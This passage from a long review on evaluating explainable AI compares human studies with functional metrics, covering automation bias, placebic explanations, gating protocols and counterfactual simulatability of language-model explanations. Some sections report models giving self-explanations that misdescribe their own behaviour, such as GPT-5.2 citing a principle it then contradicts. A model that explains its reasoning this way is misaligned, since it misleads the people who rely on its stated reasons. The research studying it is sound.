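A designer who relied on the ratings would pick the photos after the prediction experiment and the ingredient list after the decision experiment. Yet the ingredient list made people more likely to accept the AI's mistakes, a form of automation bias. Prediction accuracy was the same for both explanations, so it did not reveal this problem.

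Buçinca and colleagues think the results diverge because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can skip it. Participants found the ingredient lists more demanding, so those making decisions may have accepted the AI's answer to save effort. In a small follow-up that fits this account, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them attend to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the photos, as most people in the prediction experiment had.

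This is stronger evidence against ratings than against forward simulation, which missed a difference but did not reverse one. The difference also appeared only when the AI was wrong. At the AI's actual error rate, the figures in the table give about 74% correct decisions with photos and 73% with ingredients. If the AI were wrong half the time, they would give about 71% and 65%.

The decision experiment also allowed comparisons that a prediction task can't. People got 46% right on their own, 68% when shown the AI's answers, and 74% when shown explanations as well. Explanations helped, but the AI alone would have scored 75%. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

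### Explanations that carry no information

A placebic explanation looks like a reason but carries no information. The idea comes from 1978 research by the psychologist Ellen Langer and others, which found that people would accept uninformative excuses for small inconveniences.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether satisfaction ratings can be used to tell such explanations from real ones. They asked 189 people in the US to choose the age at which fictional people should start claiming Social Security, the state pension, to collect the most over their lifetimes. After each of ten practice cases, participants saw the best answer according to a pension calculator. One group saw only this answer, another also saw a placebic explanation, and the third also saw what the researchers call an actionable explanation. For a single person who should wait until 70,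 the placebic text said only that filing at 70 would pay the most in the long run. The actionable text gave the person's long lifespan as the reason to wait for higher monthly payments. Everyone then did ten test cases without explanations.

The actionable group missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, the no-explanation group by 2.87 and the placebic group by 3.05. The actionable group's error was significantly smaller than the placebic group's, but not significantly smaller than the no-explanation group's (p = 0.07). The actionable group also earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than both other groups. Yet it was about as satisfied with the AI agent as the placebic group. A statistical test put the difference within half a point on a seven-point scale, so satisfaction ratings alone would not have shown that only the actionable explanations helped people learn.

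The placebic group was no more satisfied with the practice session than the group that saw no explanations, so the study does not show that people like any explanation better than none. People with smaller errors gave higher ratings to the practice session (a correlation of −0.39 with error) and to the explanations' power to explain (−0.32). But they gave these ratings after a test that showed them their errors, so they may have been rating their own success.

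The fraud analysts showed the opposite pattern. They rated placebo explanations lower, but their decisions were no worse with them. Ratings can therefore miss a real difference in performance among novices and, among experts, suggest a difference that doesn't exist.

### Explanations written by language models

When a language model explains an answer in prose, researchers can test the explanation's counterfactual simulatability, which is whether a person who reads it can predict the model's answers to related questions. They can't check prose against the model's output one feature at a time, as they can with a bar chart of feature scores.

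Chen and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 said a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly was hard to find there too, but it said it was not. The explanation was sensible but gave the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would behave.

Their test has four steps:

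1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes related questions that the explanation seems to bear on.
3. People work out which answer the explanation implies for each one, or mark the question as unsettled.
4. The model answers the related questions.

Two scores follow:

Precision = (questions the model answers as implied) / (questions for which the explanation implies an answer)

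Generality = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of those questions)

If an explanation implies how the model will answer six out of ten questions, and the model answers five of those six as implied, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 0.83. Generality is higher when the six questions cover more varied subjects.

Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged about 80% precision on yes/no questions. Precision fell from 83% to 38% when a model had to defend an answer it had rejected, so the test can distinguish good explanations from bad ones. People's plausibility ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02). Training models to write explanations that people approve of may therefore do little to make those explanations more informative.

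Precision lacks a control condition without explanations, and a reader might predict many of the answers without help. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, included such a control, asking 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but the gain in confidence is far more striking than the gain in accuracy. Because the explanations always came second, even the small gain in accuracy may come from seeing the question again.

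The result also varied with how the follow-up questions were written. Accuracy fell by 2 points on questions from GPT-3.5 and rose by 6 points on questions that included extra background facts. When a follow-up barely differed from the original question, many people already predicted the answer correctly and had little room to improve.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, allow for this by dividing the gain by the room for improvement:

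Normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors' accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33% of the possible improvement. The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose records differed in one or two details, and found gains of 11% to 37%. However, the predictors were other language models, and whether they can stand in for people is a separate question.

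Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. This reduced the gain only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and the reduction was smaller for the other families. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could have supplied without knowing how the first one reached its answer. Between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men to spare four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but when the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

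Longer outputs are harder to test because nobody can predict a whole summary word for word. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, used a language model to split each explanation into separate points, then had people check whether those points appeared in the model's output for a new input. Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. The medical figures are less certain because the language model split those explanations correctly only 57% of the time. This method also tests whether the model does what its explanation implies, without asking anyone to make a prediction.

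Most of these tests use questions chosen by the researchers. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for odd behaviour in models' responses to real user prompts and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30.

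They then asked a language model to predict which edits would change such behaviour. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve the predictions, although the same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers planted the fault. The tools' output usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. A good result on a planted fault is therefore weak evidence that a tool will explain a natural one.

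Developers have also begun to train models on this kind of test. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses models' observed behaviour on changed inputs to teach them to write more predictive explanations. Training on the test may make its scores less reliable, as can happen with functional metrics when methods optimise for them.

### Cost, sample size and replication

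Human studies can be fairly cheap. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one more method at $50 per task. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) reports a total cost of about £5,000, and estimates that a study comparing one condition with a baseline would cost £1,400. But the $50 pays about 30 crowd workers for a few minutes each, while the main fraud experiment took about 60 hours of professional work, covering 3,500 reviews at about a minute each. Buçinca and colleagues accept that realistic tasks are expensive, and call for cheaper tests that correctly predict how people will perform in real settings.

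Small samples are a more serious problem. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies and found that 88% gave no reason for their sample size. In 68%, the conclusions extended well beyond the people studied, to "users" or "people" in general.

The remedy is to calculate the sample size in advance from the smallest effect that would matter. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. To detect a rise in accuracy from 62% to 82%, roughly what GradCAM achieved on huskies and wolves, a study needs about 75 independent answers in each of two separate groups. To detect Hong and Roth's rise from 61.4% to 63.4%, it needs about 9,200 per group. Answers from the same person are not fully independent, so studies usually need more than this, although testing each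 person under both conditions can reduce the number. A larger sample won't help if the participants differ too much from the tool's intended users. Suh and colleagues found many studies that used college students to test tools meant for doctors or pilots.

Replication is difficult partly because studies measure different things. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) notes that researchers define interpretability in their own ways, so comparing a new system with an old one may require a new experiment. Poor reporting makes replication even harder. According to *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of heat-map studies, almost half of the studies did not report statistical analyses.

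Better reporting and shared materials would solve part of the problem. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends that researchers report how they recruited and paid participants, how many saw each condition, and exactly which statistical test they used. Colin and colleagues released their data and software. Because each participant saw only one condition, other teams can add a method without repeating the whole experiment. Those teams should still run a new no-explanation group, since their crowd workers may differ from the original ones.

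## The case for one protocol that joins both kinds of test

A functional test can show that the chart of a fraud score matches the model, and a human study can show that analysts read the chart as intended, learn from it or make better decisions with it. Neither test can replace the other, so a retailer that claims its chart both explains the model and helps analysts needs both results.

Sokol and Vogt (2024) write in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that a correct but ineffective explanation wastes effort, while an effective but incorrect one can do harm by convincing people of something false about the model. Functional tests alone would pass the ineffective explanation, and human studies alone could pass the harmful one.

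People seem to approve of explanations that have little to do with the model. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged which explanations helped them understand how a language model had reached its answer. They gave the best ratings to explanations written afterwards, independently of the model's reasoning. The model's own reasoning traces came last and were rated helpful in 56.5% of responses. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) tested heat maps for a model that estimated people's ages from photographs. Participants rated good maps 5.37 out of 7 and random ones 4.71, and faulty maps did not significantly lower their trust in the model.

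But the language-model study also measured whether people could spot wrong answers, and found that they got worse at it as the explanations became more convincing. So a human test that measures more than ratings can catch some harmful explanations without a functional test.

If a retailer only wants to know whether the chart helps analysts lose less money on similar orders, a decision test is enough. But an incorrect chart may stop helping when the orders change, as in the earlier case of the device and the odd addresses. A decision test also gives little help in explaining a failure, as in the main fraud experiment. Even studies that measure understanding of the model often don't test understanding of the explanation. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) points out that the usual human tests don't directly establish whether people understood the explanation itself.

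Both kinds of test also have to examine the same explanation. Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein's *Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations* draws on a reading of 1,012 papers about systems that recommend things such as films, products and jobs. Papers that proposed new methods mainly evaluated the methods' raw output, while user studies evaluated finished explanations, which the researchers had often made up. If one team shows that SHAP's scores are correct and another shows that people understand a hand-made bar chart, neither has shown that people understand SHAP's scores.

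### What the existing proposals require

Sokol and Vogt propose testing the technical and social parts of an explanation system separately. *An operational framework for guiding human evaluation in Explainable and Trustworthy AI* (Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral, 2023) offers a method for planning user studies. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a seminar that began in March 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes tests for explanations in medical devices.

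| Proposal | Tests by computation | Tests with people | Order | Rule for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokol and Vogt | Correctness and other properties of the method's output | Whether the presentation works for its users | Separate parts, then groups of parts, then the whole system | None |
| Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral | None | Ratings, choices, forward simulation, or finding a change that alters the output | Plan, instruct, test | Participants must pass a comprehension check |
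| Stumpf and colleagues | Correctness and stability | Understanding, trust, reliance and performance | Computation first | The explanation must be mathematically sound, with no pass mark |
| Lago and colleagues | Stability, plausibility and correctness | Usefulness to clinicians | As listed | The explanation must pass each test, with no pass marks |

Sokol and Vogt borrow their approach from software engineering, where developers test components individually, then together, and finally check whether the program meets its users' needs. LIME, for example, has separate components for representing the features, sampling altered copies of the input and generating the explanation. A tester could check each component by computation, then test the finished explanation, a bar chart, with analysts. If the chart failed, the tester could use the earlier results to help locate the fault.

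Sokol and Vogt also expect this approach to make some tests unnecessary. A new algorithm for producing counterfactuals would need only computational tests, because researchers have already tested that type of explanation thoroughly with people. A model simple enough to serve as its own explanation would need only human tests. Skipping the computational tests is sound in that case, at least for correctness. Skipping user studies for a new counterfactual algorithm is doubtful, because Sokol and Vogt themselves warn that results from user studies tend not to carry over from one setting to another. For example, evidence that bank customers understand counterfactuals about loans would not show that fraud analysts understand counterfactuals about orders.

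Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral describe human studies in much more detail. A researcher first decides whether to ask open or closed questions, picks from nine goals an explanation might serve, such as speeding up decisions or exposing faults, and chooses the audience. The researcher then states the hypotheses, registers the plan in advance and gets ethical approval. Participants receive instructions, answer comprehension questions and do the main task. A software toolkit produces a questionnaire template.

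In the first example, 13 people, mostly master's students, classified wines using decision trees. They were more accurate with a five-layer tree than with a three-layer one, but took an average of 41 seconds per question instead of 30. The trees were the models themselves, so their correctness as explanations was not in doubt. If they had been simplified approximations of a neural network, participants' wrong answers could have come from a poor approximation or from misreading the tree, and the method has no step for telling these apart.

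In a second study, 9 of 47 people failed the comprehension check and did not continue. Such a check helps catch poor instructions. But if a fifth of the intended users can't read a decision tree, their failure is a finding about the tree, and results from the other 38 will make it look better than it is.

Stumpf and colleagues argue most directly that researchers should confirm an explanation is technically valid before running user studies on it. The seminar's participants then designed three example studies, but only one includes that step.

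In that example, the designers of a system that screens job applicants want to know whether people can use its explanations to judge its fairness. They list correctness, stability and coverage as properties to compute, and understanding, trust, satisfaction and views on fairness as things to measure in participants. Correctness matters because an incorrect explanation could hide the model's use of a protected attribute such as sex.

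The second example asks medical experts to correct a model that classifies tumours. They see 20 images, of which the model gets about three wrong. A control group works without explanations. The researchers retrain the model on the experts' corrections and measure whether it improves. In the third example, nurses decide which patient should get the one free bed in an intensive care unit, first alone and then with a ranking from an AI that is right 80% of the time. The researchers report results separately for right and wrong advice, which would reveal the kind of problem the ingredient lists caused in the meal experiment. Both designs measure an outcome well, but neither includes a computed test of the explanations. If the explanations didn't help, the researchers would not know whether the explanations were incorrect.

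Lago and colleagues propose the strictest sequence. An explanation must stay stable under small changes to the image, then agree with experts' annotations, then match the model, all before clinicians try it. The first three tests can use existing data, so clinicians spend no time on explanations that fail them. They leave the thresholds to each application. They demonstrated the three computed tests on two heat-map methods, using 150 synthetic mammograms, but did not run the study with clinicians.

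### A study that measured both sides

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to a joined protocol in practice. They computed functional metrics for eight versions of Shapley values, showed the same eight to people, and tested whether the metrics predicted people's responses.

The versions differ in what they substitute for a missing feature. The earlier invented order used the values of an ordinary order, but a method could instead use zeros or values copied from other customers, and the bars would change. Existing software also takes different computational shortcuts for different versions, which makes comparisons unfair. To avoid this, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks of the same type to produce the bars for every version.

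The study used five datasets, covering maternal health, two kinds of credit, income and card fraud, with two models for each. The 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews, about 100 each. For each case, they saw the model's score and the case details. Except in the no-explanation control, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest scores and a few short sentences based on the chart. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the chart as clear or confusing. The order was random, each participant worked with several versions, and the design was blinded.

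Oliveira e Silva and colleagues analysed the reviews with mixed-effects models, which are regressions that separate a treatment's effect from differences between participants and between items. They also adjusted for the AI model's uncertainty, its error on each case and the participant's experience.

The last three columns of the table are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are compared with no explanation, and clarity is compared with the average explanation. Someone who gets 75% of cases right without an explanation has 3 to 1 odds of being right. An odds ratio of 1.19 would raise those odds to 3.57 to 1, or about 78% of cases right.

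| Version | What replaces a missing feature | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean | The average value | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | A random value within a set range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | Values taken together from another case | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
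| Joint-marginal | Values taken separately from different cases | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | Values from similar cases | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | Values from altered cases that reach a target output | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

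No version of the explanations reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful gain. For the joint-marginal version, the standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.7 for the odds ratio, so someone with 75% accuracy might drop to 71% or rise to 84%. The explanations didn't save time either. A typical decision took 16% longer with the zero version.

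All eight confidence ratios were above 1, with the clearest increases for the conditional, counterfactual and mean versions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations create a serious risk of automation bias. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a bad sign, but to show automation bias they would need to find that people accepted more of the model's mistakes when they saw an explanation, and they report no such comparison.

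Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked the networks' bars against a slower, more exact calculation. The two methods agreed on the most important feature about 90% of the time for the zero and filtered conditional versions, but only 63% of the time for conditional and 53% for counterfactual. The networks were therefore least accurate for the two versions that raised confidence most. Participants may have been responding partly to errors in the bars, although the paper attributes the differences to the definitions.

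In the final step, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether an explanation's metrics predicted how people would respond to it, again allowing for the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience. None of the standard metrics was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that sparse explanations are easier to understand. But every chart showed four bars, however many features had non-zero scores. Sparser explanations therefore did not give people less to read, and the result is weak evidence about whether shorter charts would help.

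This step also left out the most important outcome, accuracy, and tested only whether metrics predict clarity and confidence. A metric that failed to predict confidence might still be good, because the extra confidence in this study came with no reliable gain in accuracy.

Only 5 of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, although the paper emphasises them. Their typical decision was about 12% faster than the other participants', but no more accurate. This comparison is a poor test of expertise because only one of the five datasets was about fraud.

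Five of the seven authors give addresses at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, so this evidence is also less independent. There is no obvious sign of a commercial slant, since the results are unfavorable to the explanations that such companies provide. But Sérgio Jesus and Pedro Bizarro also worked on both earlier experiments with fraud analysts, and three disappointing results from overlapping teams are weaker evidence than three from separate teams. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues have released the review data, so others can check the analysis, although the fraud dataset is proprietary.

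As an end-to-end protocol, the study covers correctness and decisions but not the two steps between them. Participants were asked whether a chart was clear, but the study didn't test whether they had read it correctly or could predict the model's behavior, so it can't show why accuracy stayed flat.

### Whether a functional gate discards useful explanations

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed people all eight versions, whatever their scores. Lago and colleagues would show people only explanations that had passed the computed tests. This screening saves money, but it might discard explanations that would have helped people.

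The results for the eight Shapley versions partly support this objection. The zero version scored best on deletion and the filtered conditional version scored best on insertion, but participants found both confusing. The joint-marginal version, which they found clearest, was in the middle on deletion and tied for last on insertion, so a gate that kept only the winner on each metric would have discarded it.

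However, the joint-marginal version did not reliably improve decisions, so the gate would have removed a chart that people found clear, but no other loss was shown. How clear people find an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people trusted answers less when they found the reasoning traces unhelpful, and this helped them because most of those answers were wrong. The example also assumes a gate that passes only the best-scoring versions. A gate that rejected only very poor scores might have passed all eight.

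There is better evidence for rejecting very poor explanations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 200 people predicted a simulated AI's outputs from highlighted parts of a time series. The highlights overlapped the part that the AI used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A gate that rejected explanations at 70% or below would have removed ones that helped less, but one that required nearly 100% overlap might also have removed some that worked just as well. These percentages come from a synthetic task with a known answer, so they can't be converted into a pass mark for deletion or insertion tests on a real model.

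Letting incorrect explanations through also does harm. The same paper describes an experiment on identifying architectural styles, in which incorrect explanations worsened the joint performance of people and AI and left participants worse at the task when they later did it alone.

The objection is much stronger against a gate based on plausibility. Lago and colleagues describe a classifier that uses patient information in the image background to tell sick patients from healthy ones. A correct heat map would not match the experts' annotations, so in their sequence it would fail before anyone tested whether it was correct. Yet it might be the most useful explanation the hospital could get, because it would expose a model that should not be in use. Lago and colleagues distinguish the two properties and recommend measuring them independently, but their sequence doesn't allow for this. It would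 be safer to record plausibility without using it to reject explanations, and to inspect the model whenever an explanation is correct but implausible.

A gate can also wrongly fail an explanation by testing it for something it is not meant to show. Sokol and Vogt give the example of an underground railway map, which distorts distances and directions but is true enough for planning a journey. The map would fail a test of distances but pass a test of the order of stations. Infidelity likewise tested the SHAP and Occlusion-1 charts of the invented order for something they were not meant to show, so a gate's metric has to match the purpose of the explanation.

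Some incorrect explanations help, at least for a while. The incorrect address-mismatch chart, for example, might prompt a useful check. A gate on correctness would discard the chart, and it should do so if the retailer intends to tell analysts that the chart explains the score. The retailer could still test the chart as a list of things to check and describe it that way.

Despite these losses, a gate makes the human study more precise. If the 3,735 reviews were spread evenly over eight versions and a control, each would get about 415. With only two versions and a control, each would get 1,245, and the margins of error would shrink by roughly 40%. If the estimate for the joint-marginal version stayed the same, its interval would be about 0.96 to 1.48 instead of 0.8 to 1.7. Researchers could use a small share of the freed reviews to test a random sample of rejected explanations. If those helped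 people as much as the accepted ones, the gate would need a different metric or a lower pass mark.

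## Whether functional scores predict human results

Most studies that have looked for a link between functional scores and how people do with an explanation have found little or none. In the experiment with eight versions of Shapley values, for example, none of the standard metrics predicted how clear people found a chart or how confident it made them. Functional tests cost far less than human studies, so if their scores did predict human results, a retailer could compare dozens of charts by computation and ask its analysts to test only the one that scored best.

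These studies usually report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1, human results rise in a perfect straight line with the functional score, and at 0 the two have no straight-line relationship. A bad metric will produce a low r, but so will several other factors, most of which are present in the early studies.

### The early comparisons

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, tested three heat-map methods on a model that recognises emotions in photographs of faces. They ranked each photo's pixels by a method's scores and hid all but the top 5%. The 62 participants said whether the face was happy or angry, or that they didn't know, and then saw the same photo with more and more pixels showing, up to 60%. The model also classified the masked photos, which amounts to a version of the insertion metric.

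People did best with Guided Backpropagation and worst with the plain gradient, and the gap was widest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. The three methods had no consistent ranking in the model's own results. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that metrics computed without people don't represent what matters to people.

However, participants labelled the emotion, not the model's output. They could do that without learning anything about the model, as long as they could make out a face from scattered pixels. Guided Backpropagation's maps resemble an edge detector's outlines, as the weight-randomisation check showed, and people can tell a smile from a scowl by the outline of the mouth. The study therefore seems to have measured how visible each method left the face. An edge detector with no connection to the model might have scored best. The result is therefore little evidence of whether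 functional scores predict how well people understand a model.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) used a task closer to a real decision. Its 320 lay participants saw a photo with a classifier's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some also saw a heat map. There were two sets of photos, one of a thousand categories, including many everyday objects, and one of dog breeds. For two heat-map methods, the researchers compared people's accuracy with three overlap metrics, including intersection over union and the pointing game.

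The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for GradCAM on the general photos, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for GradCAM on the dog photos and the other method on both sets. People often answered correctly even when the heat map largely missed the object.

All three metrics compare the heat map with a box that people drew around the object, so they don't measure correctness. The comparison also used only photos that the classifier had labelled correctly, where the right answer was always to accept the label, so it could not show whether better heat maps help people catch the classifier's mistakes.

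People's accuracy also varied little with the heat map they saw, so any metric had little to predict. Across the full set of general photos, including ones the classifier got wrong, people were right 72.6% of the time with GradCAM, 72.4% with no heat map, and 72.1% with maps from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. Since maps unrelated to the classifier worked about as well as GradCAM's, people's answers can't have depended much on how good the maps were.

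The metric comparison by Colin and colleagues avoids some of these problems because their participants predicted the model's output and the deletion metric doesn't use hand-drawn boxes. They found that deletion scores did not predict which methods would help. If anything, the relationship was negative, since the methods that helped least on the wolf and leaf tasks had some of the best deletion scores.

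A much cruder measure did better than deletion scores on one task. Colin and colleagues used JPEG compression as a rough measure of each heat map's visual complexity. On the husky and wolf task, the simplest maps were the most useful. This suggests a reason why deletion scores failed. Heat-map methods differ in how easy their maps are to read as well as in how correct they are. If the more correct maps were also harder to read, the two effects could cancel out. Six methods per task were too few to separate them.

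*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* summarises a study by Kares and colleagues that compared three heat-map methods using functional metrics, tests of understanding and self-reports. The best method depended on the type of measure, so even the human measures gave no single result for a functional score to predict.

### What a weak correlation can mean

A low correlation may mean that the metric is bad. If a deletion test mostly measures how a model responds to greyed-out patches in a photo, we should not expect its scores to predict human results.

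The human measure may also be noisy. When chance affects people's answers, the correlation that a study can expect to observe is:

Observed r = true r × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in human scores that reflects real differences between explanations. Nguyen and colleagues had about 30 people for each method, each judging 30 of the 450 photos, so a typical photo got about two answers per method and its human score would almost always be 0%, 50% or 100%. If the true rates of correct answers averaged 80%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, two answers per photo would give a reliability of about 0.25, and even a perfect metric would reach an r of only about 0.50. With 30 answers per photo, its r could reach 0.91. On those assumptions, the observed correlation of 0.22 might reflect a true correlation of about 0.44, but the correlations near zero would stay near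 zero after the same correction.

A narrow range of scores has a similar effect. Researchers mostly compare established methods and seldom include very poor explanations. If r is the correlation across a wide range of explanations, and u is the spread of scores in the study as a fraction of the spread in that wide range, the study can expect:

Narrow-range r = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

A correlation of 0.80 falls to 0.32 when the study covers a quarter of the spread, although the underlying relationship is the same. (The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter around it.)

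Finally, functional and human scores may measure different properties, since a correct explanation can still be useless to its reader. In that case, a better metric or a larger sample would not raise the correlation between them.

Human tests can also measure different things, as the prediction and decision tasks in the meal experiment did. *How explainable AI affects human performance* still describes prediction tasks as highly informative for AI developers and safety evaluators. A functional score might therefore predict what a developer needs to know but not what a fraud analyst decides.

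Studies that compare existing methods can't easily separate these causes, because the methods differ in appearance, complexity and errors. A better study design varies only the correctness of the explanation.

### Changing only the correctness

The time-series experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, mentioned earlier, is the only one of this kind among the studies discussed here. To set correctness exactly, the researchers simulated the AI instead of training a model. They generated randomly fluctuating curves of 200 points, then added a 30-point peak for class A or a 30-point valley for class B at a random position. The simulated AI always classified a curve by the added peak or valley, which was hard to identify from the curve alone because the fluctuations produced others of about the same size.

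A heat map highlighted the part of the curve the AI had supposedly used. In the fully correct condition, the highlight covered the added peak or valley. For the other conditions, the researchers shifted it sideways. At 70% correctness, it still covered roughly 21 of the 30 points in the peak or valley, and the rest fell on an irrelevant stretch next to them. The heat maps otherwise looked the same in every condition. They showed where to look but not whether to expect a peak or a valley, so participants could not tell the answer from the colours.

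Each of the 200 participants saw one level of correctness. They predicted the AI's class for 20 curves and learned the answer after each one, then predicted it for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would get half of them right. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

| Correctness | Mean accuracy in the test | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
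| 100% | .690 | .237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | .179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | .131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | .125 | 2 of 48 |

The researchers ran two tests on each comparison. The first was an ordinary significance test of whether accuracy had dropped at all. A result that isn't significant does not show that there was no drop, because the study may have been too small to detect one. The second was a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that the drop is at least as large as a chosen margin and checks whether the data rule that out. The margin here was .10, or two extra mistakes in 20 predictions:

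t = (margin − observed drop) / standard error

Between 70% and 55% correctness, accuracy dropped by .019, with a standard error of about .026. Testing this against a drop of .10 gives a t of 3.1, above the roughly 1.66 needed to rule out a drop that large. Between 100% and 85%, accuracy dropped by .066, with a standard error of about .042. The t was 0.8, so a drop of .10 can't be ruled out there.

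| Comparison | Drop in accuracy | 95% interval | Drop detected? | Drop of .10 or more ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | .066 | −.017 to .148 | No | No |
| 100% to 70% | .146 | .070 to .222 | Yes | No |
| 100% to 55% | .165 | .090 to .240 | Yes | No |
| 85% to 70% | .081 | .019 to .142 | Yes | No |
| 70% to 55% | .019 | −.032 to .070 | No | Yes |

Correctness clearly affected how well people could predict the AI. The researchers assigned people to conditions at random and varied only correctness, so this is much stronger evidence of a link than a correlation between existing methods would be. The weak correlations in earlier studies therefore don't show that correctness is irrelevant to people.

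The researchers interpret the pattern as a threshold between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors make little difference. The lack of further decline below 70% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because people at 70% were already close to guessing. A further drop of .10 would have taken them from .544 to .444, which is worse than guessing and would be unlikely unless the misplaced highlights misled them. The non-inferiority test was therefore very likely to rule out such a drop whatever the true effect of correctness. An easier task, on which people at 70% still did fairly well, might show a steady decline instead of a threshold.

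The experiment was inconclusive about the top step, which matters most in practice because the researchers consider differences of that size plausible between real methods. They had planned for a standard deviation of .173, but it was .237 in the fully correct condition. With the observed spreads, a study would need about 125 people per group, instead of 51, for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of .066.

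Participants were also split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others scored close to chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower correctness mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI. Some participants may never have understood the format. When asked about the AI's pattern, 23 participants across the four conditions described only the coloured areas and didn't mention the curve underneath.

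Being able to predict the AI was also different from being able to say what it was doing. Of the 23 accurate predictors in the fully correct condition, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some of the other 11 may have known the pattern but struggled to put it into words, while others may have learned a trick for using the heat map without forming a correct idea of the AI. In the 85% condition, 17 people named the right pattern, but only 8 of them predicted accurately. A functional score that perfectly predicted one of these human measures would therefore still mispredict the other.

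Self-reports were less sensitive to correctness than either. In the fully correct condition, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% in the 70% condition and 37% in the 55% condition. The ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heat maps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but most correlations were close to zero otherwise.

A retailer couldn't learn from this experiment whether a 70% correct explanation is worse than none, because everyone saw a heat map. The experiment's correctness levels also measure overlap with a known region, and they can't be converted into deletion scores. If deletion scores track correctness poorly, explanations that are more correct could help people even though deletion scores didn't predict how much they helped. That would fit what Colin and colleagues found.

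### Metrics for counterfactuals

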